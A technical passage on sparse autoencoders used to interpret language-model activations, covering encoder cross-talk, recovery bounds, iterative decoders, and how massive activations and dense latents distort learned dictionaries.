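An SAE's encoder scores every atom once, from the original activation, so unlike OMP, it can't subtract one feature before scoring the next. Active features therefore raise the scores of absent atoms, even when the residual error is zero.

### Thresholded linear readouts

The encoder gives atom j the score

sⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ,

where training sets the weights wⱼ and the bias bⱼ. Three common rules turn these scores into a sparse code:

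- ReLU keeps every positive score.
- JumpReLU keeps a score if it exceeds a threshold learned for that atom.
- TopK keeps the k highest scores.

With all three, the encoder selects an atom when a linear function of x passes a cutoff. With ReLU, a more negative bias excludes more atoms but also lowers the strengths of those that remain, much as the penalty λ does in the LASSO. ReLU returns exactly the nonnegative LASSO code if the atoms are perpendicular and the encoder uses wⱼ = dⱼ and bⱼ = −λ. JumpReLU can avoid this shrinkage because its threshold does not change the scores that pass it.

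In the running example, x = (1, 0.5, t), and only features 1 and 2 are active. If the weights equal the atoms and the biases are zero, the scores at t = 0 are

(1, 0.5, 0.6).

TopK with k = 2 selects atoms 1 and 3, although the activation is an exact combination of atoms 1 and 2. Atom 3 gets 0.4 from feature 1 and 0.2 from feature 2, and the total exceeds atom 2's score. A positive t raises atom 3's score further.

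JumpReLU could exclude atom 3 here with a threshold of 0.7. But if features 1 and 2 both had strength 1, atom 3 would score 0.8 and pass the threshold. The same threshold would also exclude feature 3 if it were actually present with strength 0.6.

### Cross-talk and residual error

When the weights equal the atoms, substituting x = Dz + e into the score gives

sⱼ = zⱼ + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ·dⱼ) + dⱼ·e, with the sum over all i ≠ j.

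The first term is the feature's own strength, the sum is cross-talk from the other active features, and the last term comes from the residual error.

The two disturbances can be compared using the earlier example of 60 features of strength a among 16,384 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions, with 20% of the energy unexplained. The inner product of two random atoms has a standard deviation of 1/√2304 = 1/48, or about 0.02. The cross-talk from all 60 features then has a standard deviation of √60 · a/48, or 0.16a, and its largest value over all inactive atoms is about 4.4 times that.

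| Source | Energy | Largest effect on an inactive atom |
|---|---|---|
| Active features (cross-talk) | 60a² | 0.71a |
| Residual error in a random direction | 15a² | 0.36a |
| Both | 75a² | 0.80a |

The variances of the two disturbances add, so their combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate maxima. Removing all of the residual error would lower the highest false score only from 0.80a to 0.71a. With a one-pass encoder, the features that the dictionary explains can therefore contribute more to false scores than the residual error does.

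Cross-talk also changes the scores of true features, and the lowest of the 60 scores is typically about 0.6a. Since some inactive atoms score higher, TopK with k = 60 would select about 58 of the true features and two false atoms. Without the residual error, it would select fewer than one false atom on average. By the same estimate, TopK usually selects the whole support only up to about k = 40.

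TopK misses weak features much more often. If one of the 60 has strength 0.5a, TopK selects it less than a fifth of the time, because the cutoff is around 0.67a. OMP would usually find it after removing the other features.

### What learned weights can repair

An encoder's weights don't have to equal its atoms. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the direction that represents a feature from the direction that reads it out. The directions for "cat" and "happy" may overlap, but linear readouts can still separate the two features perfectly if each readout is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. The paper shows that even highly correlated feature directions can allow accurate readouts.

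In the running example, one can choose each wⱼ to have inner product 1 with its own atom and 0 with the other two. The scores become

(1 − 0.485t, 0.5 − 0.485t, 1.21t),

and TopK selects the right atoms for t < 0.29. The weights remove cross-talk completely, though they also make atom 3 respond more strongly to the residual error, with a score of 1.21t instead of 0.825t.

This repair works because the example has three independent atoms in three dimensions. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions does not allow it. Let G be the m × m matrix whose entry in row j and column i is wⱼ·dᵢ. Its rank is at most d. If every diagonal entry is 1, so that each readout responds correctly to its own feature, then the squares of all the entries add up to at least m²/d. The root-mean-square overlap between a readout and another feature's atom is therefore at least

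√((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the limit is 0.0193. Random atoms used as their own readouts have 0.0208, so the best possible weights would reduce average cross-talk by only 7%. In the example, this would lower the highest cross-talk from 0.71a to about 0.66a.

Training can still reduce cross-talk between features that often occur together, but it increases cross-talk between pairs that rarely do. This increase matters when an input contains a new combination. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrated this with three features in two dimensions. They trained an SAE on activations that contained either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3. After they added a layer to the encoder, the SAE recovered these combinations almost perfectly, but on activations containing features 1 and 3, it returned only supports it had seen in training.

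### How many dimensions one pass needs

The estimates above treat atoms as random and ask what happens on a typical support. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this approach into a theorem. It makes the following assumptions:

- The support contains at most k features and is fixed before the atoms are drawn.
- The atoms are independent and uniformly distributed over all directions.
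- The strengths are at most 1 in absolute value and independent of the atoms, but can otherwise have any distribution.
- The residual error is independent of the atoms and strengths. Its coordinates are independent, with mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution of scale σ.

The decoder uses the atoms as weights. Let ε be the largest acceptable error in any score, and reserve a share α of it for the residual error and the rest for cross-talk. If

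d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ₁) / ((1 − α)²ε²) and σ ≤ √c · αε / √ln(2m/δ₂),

then every score is within ε of the true strength, with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. Here c is an unspecified positive constant, so the noise condition gives a rate but no usable number.

The dimension condition follows from a tail bound. Cross-talk on a given atom exceeds u with probability at most 2exp(−du²/2k), so the probability that it exceeds u on at least one of the m atoms is at most 2m exp(−du²/2k). For fixed ε and δ₁, the required number of dimensions grows as k ln m.

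As a corollary, some cutoff recovers the support, separating active from inactive atoms, if the weakest active atom's true strength exceeds the largest error on an active atom plus the largest error on an inactive one. It is therefore enough for the weakest active atom to have a true strength above 2ε.

With 60 features of strength 1, no residual error and a 5% chance of failure, this guarantee requires about 6,400 dimensions. In 2,304 dimensions, it covers at most 21 features. The direct estimate was less strict, partly because the theorem bounds the tails conservatively. Vompa also tested a normal approximation like the one above, with 40,000 trials per setting. It closely matched the actual failure rate when failures were rare.

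The fixed split of ε is conservative too. Only the combined cross-talk and residual error has to stay below ε, so one can be larger when the other is small. In the 60-feature example, the separate maxima add up to 1.07a, but the actual combined maximum is about 0.80a.

Garg and colleagues ask for much more: a single set of atoms and readouts that gives accurate scores for every possible support of size k. They prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² ln m is enough, and that no linear readout can do with fewer than a constant times

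(k²/ln k) · ln(m/k).

The extra factor of about k arises because, on the worst support, all the cross-talk on one atom can have the same sign. To keep the total below ε, each overlap has to be below about ε/k. In the 60-feature example, if the active features are the 60 atoms most similar to some inactive atom, that atom scores about 3.7a. On a typical support, the highest cross-talk is 0.71a.

Garg and colleagues prove the lower bound using the fact that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have large entries elsewhere. They apply this to every large group of features to show that some readout overlaps noticeably with at least 2k atoms. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so activating those k features together pushes the error above ε. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and a nonlinear activation function does not significantly increase the number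 of features that a linear readout can handle.

However, the lower bound applies only when ε > √5 · k^1.5/√m. For 60 active features and 16,384 atoms, ε must exceed 8, which is useless when strengths are at most 1. With ε = 0.5, the bound covers at most nine active features in a dictionary of this size. The condition also fails for a million features with 100 active, so the theorem does not prove the figure of about 20,000 dimensions that the same formula gave for that case. The figure only illustrates how the requirement grows.

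Language-model features probably fall between the typical case and the worst case. Related features tend to occur together, and if their atoms are also similar, their cross-talk adds up to more than it would for a random support. Assuming a random support is therefore too optimistic, but few real inputs will activate the worst-case support.

### Replacing the encoder with a solver

The amortisation gap is the difference between an encoder's code and the best code that a separate optimisation for each input could find. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-pass encoder always has this gap if there are more features than dimensions and the encoder must handle every code with up to k ≥ 2 active features.

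The proof again uses the matrix G. When only feature i is active, the ReLU output must equal its strength on atom i and zero on every other atom, so Gᵢᵢ = 1 and the other entries in that column are zero or negative. When features i and j are both active, atom j must still receive its exact strength, so Gⱼᵢ cannot be negative. All off-diagonal entries are therefore zero, and G is the identity matrix, which has rank m. The rank of G cannot exceed d, so this is impossible when m > d.

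The theorem is about recovering exact strengths. If strengths can differ by any factor, a similar argument applies to recovering the support with ReLU or JumpReLU, because a strong enough feature will either hide a weak one or activate a false atom unless the overlap is exactly zero. But if strengths stay within a limited range, the encoder can still select the right atoms on most inputs, as Vompa's theorem shows for random atoms.

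O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features, three of them active, in eight dimensions. They scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches decoded coefficients to true features one to one and averages the absolute correlations. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one. Starting from the standard encoder's codes and optimising each code separately gave the highest score. The data had no residual error, so the entire gap came from decoding.

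O'Neill and colleagues then trained SAEs with different encoders on GPT-2 small and measured how well a language model's description of each atom predicted where it was active. The median score was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the standard encoder and an iterative solver. Stronger encoders therefore do not necessarily give less interpretable features. But each method learned its own dictionary, and they had not optimised the iterative solver for this scale, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of decoding.

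In an earlier experiment, described in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Lewis Smith (2024) kept the dictionary fixed and replaced trained encoders with gradient pursuit. At the same number of active atoms, the language model's predictions were clearly better when gradient pursuit's reconstructions replaced the original activations than when the encoder's did. For an example feature, the two methods largely agreed on strong activations, but their weak activations were barely correlated. Smith could not tell whether the weak activations were noise or real features that the methods detected differently. Engels and colleagues found that gradient pursuit helped only slightly on the later Gemma Scope SAEs.

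One argument for keeping the encoder simple is that a more powerful method might find "features" that the network does not use. Smith explains that researchers at Anthropic preferred SAEs partly for this reason, as it seemed implausible to them that a network runs an iterative solver to read its own activations. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because an activation is itself the product of many rounds of computation. Vompa adds that transformers can provably carry out iterative sparse decoding, though this does not show that trained language models do it. Using a solver on an SAE's dictionary is a compromise, since the atoms still come from a method with a simple encoder.

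### Separating bad atoms from bad decoding

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested dictionaries and decoders separately on artificial data, with random feature directions and strengths between 0 and 1. Their solver was FISTA, a fast algorithm for the LASSO. In the main experiments, ten features were active at a time. They held out some combinations of features for testing.

With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes well at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, with an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on new ones. The researchers then froze each SAE's dictionary and replaced only the encoder. The results for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs with 5,000 features were roughly as follows.

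| Dictionary | Decoder | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | SAE encoder | 0.25 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA with the best λ | 0.4 |
| True | FISTA | 0.95 |

The solver helped somewhat, but correct atoms mattered much more. Changing λ by a factor of more than a thousand did not close the gap, and starting FISTA from the encoder's code gave the same result as starting from zero. The ReLU encoder activated about 120 atoms, of which about 1% were correct, and the TopK encoder activated about ten, of which 3% were correct.

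With only 100 features, TopK learned a good dictionary, whose atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions. FISTA on these atoms reached an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations, while the TopK encoder's MCC levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 in tests of the same size. Only about half of the encoder's selections were correct, and cross-talk can explain most of the mistakes. With ten active features in 47 dimensions, as in one set of these tests, the earlier estimation method predicts that 56% of selections would be correct even with perfect atoms.

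The paper's conclusion that the dictionary is the bottleneck therefore fits the larger problems better than the one with 100 features, where the atoms were good enough for a solver to make a large difference.

Better dictionaries are hard to learn at scale. The researchers also tested DL-FISTA, which alternates between decoding with FISTA and updating the dictionary. With 100 features, its MCC reached 0.98 after 1,000 training examples, and SAEs did not match that even with 100,000. But with 10,000 features, DL-FISTA's MCC fell to about 0.3.

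All these artificial activations were exact sparse combinations, with no residual error. The near-perfect results with the true dictionary show that the problem is solvable in that case, but not how well FISTA would do if a fifth of the activation were unexplained. In the 60-feature example, the LASSO worked only for a narrow range of penalties with an error of that size.

For real activations, nobody knows the true codes, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how useful the codes were for classifying text. They took activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, learned dictionaries of 16,384 atoms and trained a simple linear classifier on each method's codes. Averaged over eight datasets, the accuracies were:

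| Input to the classifier | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| DL-FISTA codes | 95.79% |
| TopK SAE codes | 94.63% |
| Original activations | 95.62% |

DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets and the original activations on six. The test changed both the dictionary and the decoder, so either or both could explain the advantage over the SAE. A classifier can also do well with a wrong support if the false atoms carry the same information. The test did not include new combinations of concepts, where a solver would probably help most.

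### Encoders with built-in iteration

An SAE can include several decoding steps in its encoder and train the dictionary through them. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced MP-SAE, which does this with matching pursuit. Matching pursuit works like OMP but never refits earlier coefficients, so each atom's coefficient remains its inner product with the residual at the step when it was selected.

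In the running example, atoms 1 and 2 are perpendicular, so refitting would change nothing and MP-SAE tolerates the same errors as OMP. If two true atoms had inner product 0.4 and strengths 1 and 0.5, matching pursuit would assign them coefficients of 1.2 and 0.42, because the first coefficient includes part of the second feature.

Vompa proposed IHT-SAE, which starts with a TopK code and refines it by iterative hard thresholding. In each round, it scales the correction to the code by a learned step size η and applies ReLU after thresholding. The number of rounds does not depend on k, whereas MP-SAE needs at least k steps to select k different atoms and cannot remove a wrong one.

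If IHT-SAE starts with atoms 1 and 3 in the running example, with t = 0 and η = 1, the first round changes the code from (1, 0, 0.6) to (0.76, 0.26, 0). The second round recovers the exact code, (1, 0.5, 0). For larger errors, the decoders compare as follows.

| Decoder | Largest t with the correct support |
|---|---|
| TopK, with weights equal to the atoms | Fails at every t ≥ 0 |
| The same TopK, followed by many IHT rounds with η = 1 | 0.12 |
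| TopK, with weights that remove all cross-talk | 0.29 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 0.36 |

The main evidence for MP-SAE concerns structured dictionaries. *From Flat to Hierarchical* used artificial trees of concepts, in which atoms at different levels were perpendicular but atoms at the same level could overlap. MP-SAE was the only method tested that preserved both patterns in its learned dictionary. On images of handwritten digits, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found that MP-SAE reconstructed the data better than one-pass SAEs at every number of active atoms tested. Its dictionary contained more similar atoms overall, but the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. Subtracting each feature before choosing the next would be expected to have this effect, but the selections can't be checked for correctness because the digits have no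 known true code.

Vompa compared the methods on layer 5 of CLIP, an image model, and layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B. Every encoder used 32 active atoms, except MP-SAE, which could use fewer if it selected an atom twice. The loss columns show how much worse each model performed when the reconstruction replaced its activation.

| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen: variance explained | Qwen: added loss |
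|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

Both iterative encoders clearly improved on TopK for CLIP. For Qwen, MP-SAE cut the added loss by more than half, while 16 rounds of IHT increased it. Vompa attributes the difference to a few extremely strong coefficients in the language model's codes. Matching pursuit can subtract these before selecting weaker features, which fits the earlier finding that greedy decoding works best when feature strengths fall off quickly.

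The Qwen results also show that variance explained can be uninformative when a few coefficients dominate. It was almost identical for all the encoders, although the added loss varied by a factor of three. Each encoder had its own learned dictionary, so better atoms may account for some of the gains. On artificial data with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, where the true supports were known, Vompa found that iteration could recover features better than a one-pass readout. However, the noise in that test was random, so it was less likely to resemble a particular atom than the residual error in a language model.

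## Handling a dense component of the activation

In many language models, one or a few directions account for most of the variance in the activations. Sparse decoders handle such a dense component badly. Removing it before decoding, modeling it separately or scaling it down can help, but each remedy can also hide features of interest.

### Why a concentrated error does more harm

In the 60-feature example, the features have strength a and the residual error has length 3.9a. If the error points in a new random direction on every token, it gives some inactive atom a score of about 0.36a, but rarely the same atom twice. Any particular atom's score exceeds 0.3a in absolute value on only about one token in 5,000.

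A dense component of the same length keeps its direction from token to token, so an atom at cosine 0.2 to it gets a false score of 0.77a every time. That is well above the cutoff of 0.5a that worked for OMP. A random dictionary of this size would probably contain no atom that close, since the largest cosine would be about 0.09. But training moves atoms towards directions of high variance, so a trained dictionary usually contains several atoms that close.

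A sparse code also absorbs a concentrated error more readily than an evenly spread one. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, modelled an activation as one fixed direction plus a Gaussian part spread evenly over n − 1 other dimensions, with one perpendicular atom for each dimension. If TopK keeps K atoms, they capture on average at most

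K/(n − 1) · (2 ln(2(n − 1)) + 2)

of the Gaussian part's energy, a share of order K ln n / n. The proof bounds each captured coordinate by the largest of all n − 1, whose expected square is at most 2 ln(2(n − 1)) + 2 times the average, and multiplies by K. For K = 60 and n = 2,304 the bound is 49%, and a direct calculation gives about 18%.

One atom is enough to represent the fixed direction, and TopK keeps that atom whenever its coefficient is larger than the K-th largest Gaussian coordinate. Similarly, the LASSO with λ = 0.5a would keep 76% of the energy of a dense component of length 3.9a that lies along an atom, but almost none of the energy of an evenly spread error of the same length. Ma and colleagues used this difference to explain why SAE features that seem to detect reasoning may instead detect a recurring word such as "wait".

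If no atom lies along the dense direction v, the decoder has to combine atoms that lie only partly along it, and it can do so in many ways. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give a simple construction. Choose any unit vector u perpendicular to v and any angle ω below 90 degrees, and let

d₊ = cos ω · v + sin ω · u and d₋ = cos ω · v − sin ω · u.

Then v = (d₊ + d₋)/(2 cos ω), because the parts along u cancel. Every choice of u and ω gives an exact two-atom code, so the reconstruction error is the same for all of them. An ordinary feature could split in the same way, but the extra atom would take a slot from another feature. When v is much stronger than everything else in the activation, giving it extra slots barely increases the reconstruction error.

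A dense component with two or more dimensions adds another difficulty. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that SAEs split a multidimensional feature across several atoms when each atom represents a single direction.

### Massive activations

The largest dense components come from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early layers produce these values, which create attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the model's attention whatever their content. As a result, the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied.

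They trained TopK SAEs on ten models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.1 70B, with 64 active atoms and dictionaries four times as wide as the activations. They repeated the training for each model with different random seeds. They measured an atom's importance by setting its coefficient to zero and recording how much the model's prediction loss rose. An atom counted as matched if another run learned an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

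In GPT-2, the most important atoms were, surprisingly, less reproducible than atoms chosen at random. Of the 50 most important atoms, 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random atoms. Four other models gave similar results. But in the two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 had the smallest share of the variance, about 90% of the top 50 atoms had a match.

The unmatched atoms were mostly what Delisle and Tan call tiles, which each lie partly along PC1 and together reconstruct it. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the atoms in use, and at most 2.6% of the tiles had a match.

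The two-atom construction shows why tiles can seem so important. Let the dense component have strength g and let ω be 80 degrees. Removing both atoms leaves a squared error of g². Removing only one leaves

g²/(4 cos² ω) ≈ 8.3g²,

because the other atom's part along u no longer cancels. Measurements agree with this explanation. When Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of GPT-2's top 50 atoms that were perpendicular to PC1, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact, they still saw 97% of the original rise in loss. An atom can therefore rank as highly important without representing anything that the model uses by itself.

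Tiles also take up much of the support. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active atoms in the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B had a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1. These tokens made up 1.4–2.9% of the text, but in Qwen, about 27 such atoms were also active on an ordinary token.

Centring may explain why a component with such a rare source appears on ordinary tokens. If a share p of tokens has the value M along PC1 and the rest have zero, the mean is pM, and subtracting it gives every ordinary token the value −pM. With p = 1.4% for GPT-2, this offset would account for about 30% of the energy of ordinary tokens. The share calculated from the measured errors is 31%. For Qwen, the two figures are 94% and 95%. Much of the component on ordinary tokens therefore seems to be a constant, which could be removed by computing the mean without the extreme tokens.

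### What the variance explained hides

A dominant direction also distorts the usual measure of reconstruction. If PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained splits into

FVU = w₁ · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w₁) · FVU(rest).

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is negligible and

FVU(rest) ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁).

Delisle and Tan found this approximation accurate to within 0.2%. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, about 890 times the reported unexplained fraction. The same effect may also be why the variance explained barely differed between Vompa's encoders for a related Qwen model.

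The correction varies widely among published dictionaries. It is small for most Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, whose median factors are between 1.02 and 1.05, although at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B it is 1.25. For Gemma Scope 2 the median factor is 2.1. For Qwen Scope it is about 99, but at the early and middle layers tested it fell to about 1.03 once Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. Qwen Scope's training excluded such activations, so its SAEs were never meant to reconstruct them.

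### How a magnitude penalty changes the code

TopK limits how many atoms are active but does not penalize the size of their coefficients. An ℓ1 penalty does, so it can favor one exact code over another. In the two-atom construction, the coefficients sum to |g|/cos ω, which is 5.8|g| at 80 degrees. A single atom along v needs a coefficient of only |g|, which is the smallest possible total.

Delisle and Tan added a penalty β‖z‖₁ to the training objective of the GPT-2 SAEs. At β = 0.3, the share of the top 50 atoms with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active atoms and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. SAEs that used ReLU with an ℓ1 penalty instead of TopK reached 95–100% in all eight models tested.

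The penalty spread some alignment with PC1 across much of the dictionary, although the simple argument suggests it would confine PC1 to a single atom. The number of atoms partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to 1,307. These atoms also became more reproducible, as the share of them with a match rose from 3% to 72%.

With a fixed dictionary, the choice of decoder matters less. If an atom lies along v, the LASSO tends to use it because it incurs a smaller L1 penalty, and OMP selects it first because it has the highest score. If the dictionary contains only tiles, both decoders must use them.

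### Training without the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call a bypass, keeps PC1 out of the sparse code altogether:

1. Subtract the mean from a large sample of activations and compute the PC1 direction v.
2. Remove (v · x)v from each centred activation x.
3. Train an SAE on what remains.
4. When using the reconstruction inside the model, add back the removed component and the mean.

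The last step is essential because the model relies on PC1. Replacing PC1's coefficient with a constant raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Top 50 atoms matched, standard → bypass | FVU outside PC1, standard → bypass | Reduction in added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 5.5% → 73% | 0.141 → 0.137 | 8% |
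| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 6% → 99.5% | 0.330 → 0.218 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 39.5% → 94.5% | 0.255 → 0.243 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 87% → 93.5% | 0.208 → 0.206 | 5% |

Across the seven affected models, the share of matched atoms rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Qwen's reconstruction improved most, which is consistent with the large number of slots its standard SAE had used for PC1. The bypass uses one extra coefficient, but this explains little of the gain. With 63 sparse coefficients plus the one for PC1, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement, and the three other models tested kept 68–80%.

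The bypass had mixed effects on interpretation. For Pythia 1.4B, descriptions of the 100 most important atoms predicted where the atoms were active much better with the bypass, scoring 0.73 instead of 0.55 (chance is 0.5). For Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.74. Text classifiers using 20 atoms changed by less than one percentage point on average. The bypass therefore mainly changes which atoms appear important, and it improves reconstruction substantially only where PC1 had taken up many slots.

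Someone who cannot retrain the SAE can exclude atoms with a squared cosine of at least 0.01 to PC1 from the importance ranking. This filter removed 0.7–3.9% of the atoms in use, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 had a match. The filter does not change the code, so tiles still make up almost the whole support on tokens with massive activations.

### Are dense latents artefacts?

PC1 is an extreme case of a common pattern in which SAEs learn dense latents, atoms that are active on more than about 10% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that these latents reflect real structure in the activations, while another view treats them as a failure of training.

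In one experiment, researchers trained SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations, and trained new SAEs on the result. The new SAEs learned almost no dense latents, with dictionaries of either 16,384 or 32,768 latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, and training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents. The dense latents are therefore caused by a particular subspace of the activations.

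This experiment cannot show what the subspace is for, because any signal present on most tokens would produce the same result. Other tests give evidence of function for some dense latents, including several that track position in a sentence, paragraph or passage. Removing another pair changed how uncertain the model was, even though the pair lies in directions with almost no direct effect on the choice of next token. The change was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the scale of the final normalisation fixed, which suggests that the model uses these directions to adjust its confidence.

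Other dense latents seem to track whatever topic is current. Amplifying them moved the model's output towards a topic from the same passage. For the pairs with the strongest effects, an AI judge rated 2–5% of the results unclear when given examples from that passage, and 53–80% when given examples from other passages. A fixed description of such an atom would therefore be misleading even if the atom is real.

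Most atoms active on more than 30% of tokens came in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions, probably because SAE coefficients cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two atoms to represent a quantity that can take either sign. Each pair makes the coherence μ close to 1, so no coherence theorem applies until each pair is merged into a single signed atom.

Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, agree that the dense component is real and important but argue that it does not belong in a sparse dictionary. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with a second path in parallel, a linear map of rank 24. The reconstruction is then

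x̂ = Dẑ + ABx,

plus a constant, where B reduces the activation to 24 numbers and A maps them back. Training adjusts both paths together, so one need not specify the dense directions in advance. The second path reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. The remaining sparse codes were also better for classifying text with a few atoms, at the same sparsity.

Deng and colleagues then removed different parts of the activation and measured the model's loss.

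| What they removed | Loss, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| The component learned by the rank-24 path | 7.5 |
| The first 24 principal components | 2.8 |
| The 787 sparse features most aligned with the learned component | 2.9 |

The learned subspace almost coincided with the first 24 principal components, but removing it did far more damage than removing those components. So small differences in direction can matter a great deal, and variance is an imperfect guide to which directions the model uses. The learned component also carried meaning, since removing it reduced the accuracy of classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, whereas removing 2,048 topic-related sparse features had almost no effect.

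Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates the subspace from the atoms that represent it. All three groups found that the model uses the subspace. Individual atoms within it may track something definite, such as position, or they may just divide up the subspace in a way that differs between training runs. It is still disputed whether a sparse dictionary should represent the subspace at all, and this depends on the purpose. The dense component is best set aside when reading a support, but an account of how the model works has to include it.

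### Projecting out with an existing dictionary

The bypass and the parallel path both require training a new dictionary. If the dictionary is already fixed, one can still project out the dense directions. Let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these directions.

1. Project the activation and every atom: x̃ = x − UUᵀx and D̃ = D − UUᵀD.
2. Decode x̃ with D̃, leaving the shortened atoms as they are.
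3. Add the removed part to the result: x̂ = D̃ẑ + UUᵀx.

Projecting the dense directions out of both the activation and the atoms leaves the sparse code z unchanged. If x = Dz + Ug, where the columns of U are the dense directions and g holds their strengths, then the projected activation x̃ and the projected atoms D̃ satisfy x̃ = D̃z exactly, however large g is. A unit-length atom at cosine c to the removed subspace has length √(1 − c²) after the projection.

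The theorems and most software assume atoms of length 1, so it is tempting to rescale the shortened atoms. The running example shows why this can be a mistake. Let t in x = (1, 0.5, t) be the size of a dense component along the third axis. Projecting out that axis leaves

x̃ = (1, 0.5), d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d̃₃ = (0.4, 0.4).

The third atom now has length 0.57. If we rescale it to length 1, it becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the exact recovery coefficient θ(S) rises from 0.8 to 1.41. The third atom then scores 1.06 and atom 1 scores 1, so OMP selects the false atom first, even though the projection has removed all of the error. Without rescaling, the third atom scores 0.6, θ(S) stays at 0.8, and OMP selects atoms 1 and 2 for every t.

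But the unscaled version can never find feature 3, because the projection removed most of what distinguished it. If feature 3 is the only active one, with strength 1, the projected activation is (0.4, 0.4), which also equals 0.4d₁ + 0.4d₂. Atoms 1 and 2 each score 0.4 and atom 3 only 0.32, so OMP returns two false features.

*Towards improving discriminative reconstruction via simultaneous dense and sparse coding* (Tasissa, Theodosis et al., 2020) gives conditions that rule out this ambiguity. If the support is known and its atoms are linearly independent, the dense and sparse parts are unique as long as no nonzero combination of those atoms lies in the dense subspace. If the support is unknown, no nonzero combination of atoms from the true support and any other set of up to k atoms can lie in the dense subspace, and any 2k atoms must be linearly independent.

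The example meets the first condition, because atoms 1 and 2 are perpendicular to the third axis. It fails the second, because the three atoms span the whole space. Another two-atom code, (0.5, 0, 1.25), therefore fits equally well if the dense component is t − 1.03 instead of t. The true code has the smaller sum of absolute coefficients, 1.5 compared with 1.75, so an ℓ1 method returns it. Rescaling atom 3 lowers the other code's sum to 1.21, and the method then returns that code instead.

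A simpler sufficient test for a known support is k < 1/(√r · μ_U). Here r is the number of dense directions, and μ_U is the largest inner product between a vector in an orthonormal basis of the dense subspace and a vector in an orthonormal basis of the span of the true atoms. For k = 60 and r = 24, the test requires μ_U < 0.0034, but random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have inner products of about 0.02. The test is very conservative, since uniqueness requires only that the largest cosine between the two subspaces be below 1, and for random subspaces of these sizes it is only about 0.26.

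### Estimating the dense and sparse parts together

Projection lets the dense part absorb anything in its directions at no cost. One can instead charge a price for it:

minimise ½‖x − Ug − Dz‖₂² + ½ρ‖g‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁ over g and z.

For any code z, the best g is Uᵀ(x − Dz)/(1 + ρ). Substituting this gives an ordinary LASSO problem in which squared errors along the dense directions count ρ/(1 + ρ) times as much as other errors. Setting ρ to 0 projects the dense directions out, and a very large ρ leaves the LASSO unchanged. With ρ = 1/3 the weight is ¼, which is the same as halving the dense coordinates of the activation and of every atom before decoding.

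The same scaling can be used with OMP. In the running example it avoids both failures.

| Treatment of the third axis | Largest t at which OMP selects atoms 1 and 2 | First atom selected when only feature 3 is active |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 3 |
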